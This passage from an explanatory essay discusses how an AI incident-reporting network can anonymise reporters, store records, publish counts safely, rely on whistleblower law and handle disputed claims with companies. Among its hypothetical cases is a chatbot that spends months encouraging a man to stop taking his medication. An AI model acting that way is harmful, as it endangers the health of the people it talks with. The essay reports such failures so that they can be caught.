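Staff first have to remove direct identifiers such as names, telephone numbers and account addresses. Software helps, but it misses some identifiers and removes some harmless text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, missed 159 names in a collection of tutoring transcripts. It also removed many harmless numbers, and more than 99% of the items it labeled as driver's license numbers were something else. In the father's report, a mistake like that could delete the dose. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) describes another tool that hid the first three digits of a telephone number and left the other seven visible.

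The triplets and the Portuguese are harder to catch because neither is a name or a number. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested 53 of the Anthropic interviews that AI had already linked to a person or a small group. After Presidio had processed them, AI agents could still identify 26 to 40, depending on the model. The researchers then used a method that looks for any detail that could identify the person and rewrites only those passages. The agents identified between none and seven of the rewritten interviews, which kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve.

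The 53 were the hard cases among 1,250, so most reports would be safer than these figures suggest. But reports of unusual failures will tend to resemble the hard cases.

A safe public version of the nurse's report might read, "A hospital worker asked a chatbot to summarize a patient's notes, and the summary omitted a serious drug allergy." This version could omit the cause if, for example, the chatbot missed the allergy because part of the notes was in Portuguese. Staff should therefore finish trying to reproduce the failure, using invented notes with the same mix of languages, before they delete the original report.

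Reporters can remove some personal details themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that removes personal details from text on the user's own computer, before they send it. It is less reliable in languages other than English, and OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*. A network could include a similar tool in its reporting form and show reporters the edited text before they submit it. Reporters will often notice a revealing detail that the software missed.

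### Storing names and publishing counts

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that conversation logs are so hard to anonymize that protection requires collecting less and restricting access, as well as redaction. A network can store names and contact details in one database and edited reports in another, under different case numbers that only two or three people can match. Original transcripts need a third, more restricted store and a deletion date. Someone who stole the edited reports would then get no names, only any identifying clues the editors had missed.

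Checking a report with the AI company can undo this separation. The company needs the father's account or the exact time of the chat to find his conversation in its logs, and either could reveal that he complained. Staff should try replaying the conversation first and ask his permission before they contact the company about it.

Published counts can identify people too. Suppose a network reports 40 incidents in a state with three counties and hides any county count below 10. If it prints 21 for one county and 18 for another, anyone can work out that the third had one. To prevent this, the network has to hide a second county's count or publish only the state total. Frequent updates cause a similar problem, because a count that goes from 12 to 13 overnight shows that somebody reported yesterday.

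The minimum should count people rather than reports, since ten reports may come from one person. *CanaryBench* (2026) makes the same point about summaries of grouped conversations, since a minimum number of conversations does not guarantee that many users. It also warns that a summary can repeat an identifying detail from a single conversation, however large the group.

A strict minimum on the number of reports needed for publication could hide a rare danger. Six reports were enough to pause a COVID-19 vaccine, and a rule against publishing any count below 10 would have concealed them. Staff can instead publish less about each case, such as giving the year without the month and leaving out the location. The minimum should never stop them from investigating a single report or warning the company about it.

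### Which reporters the law protects in 2026

Employees have the clearest legal protection, but often only if they report certain things to certain people. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

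A customer-support worker who notices hundreds of complaints about self-harm probably falls outside that rule. California's general whistleblower law may help, since it covers employees who report suspected legal violations to the government or to a supervisor with authority to investigate. In the European Union, the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, but only if they learned of the breach through their work.

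The nurse works for a hospital, so SB 53's employee protections don't apply to him. American health privacy rules let hospital staff disclose patient information to an oversight agency, an accreditation body or their own lawyer if they believe patients are in danger. A private AI reporting network is not on that list, so he would be much safer sending a description of the mistake without the patient's notes.

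Ordinary users have no comparable protection for reporting AI failures, and the laws that do help them were written for other purposes. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids most standard contract terms that forbid or penalize customer reviews, so an AI company's terms of service probably can't ban the father from describing what its chatbot told him. The act offers little help if the company closes his account, and it doesn't protect him from a lawsuit if what he says is false and defamatory. Many states let courts quickly dismiss weak lawsuits that target speech on public issues.

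If a company sues an unnamed critic, many American courts require it to produce evidence for its case before they order anyone to reveal the critic's name. A New Jersey court set out an influential version of this test in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001). The test helps, but a network that has already deleted the name doesn't have to rely on it. People who use SB 53's public channel get only partial confidentiality.

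### False accusers and the company's reply

A company could reasonably object that keeping reporters' identities secret lets a competitor or an angry customer invent a failure, and that it can't defend itself against an accuser it can't identify. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify the reports it receives. This is tolerable in aviation because NASA also removes the names of others involved, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish them. An AI network that publicly blames a named company has to be more careful.

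In most cases the company needs to know what happened but not who reported it. The network can send the company the prompt, the answer, the model version and the replay results, and allow two weeks for a reply before publishing anything. If the chatbot gave a dangerous dose in 4 of 300 runs, for example, the company can check this by running the same test. The network should publish the company's reply next to its own findings.

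Replay can't settle every accusation. Suppose a man reports that a chatbot spent months encouraging his brother to stop taking his medication. The company would have to check the log, which it can't find without learning whose account it was. If the family won't agree to that, the network can keep the report and include it in its totals, but it shouldn't accuse the company by name. This is hard on an honest family, but otherwise anyone could damage a company with a story that neither the company nor the network can check.

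A network can keep reporters' names confidential while letting its own staff see them, so that staff can stop accepting reports from anyone they catch inventing them. Staff shouldn't reveal a reporter's name just because a company says a report is false, since any embarrassed company could say so. A court should decide that after seeing evidence.

To guard against manipulation of its earthquake shaking maps, USGS produces a version without the public's reports, so anyone can see how much difference those reports make. An AI network could likewise publish two totals, one for all the reports it has received and one for those it has confirmed by replay or from a company's logs.
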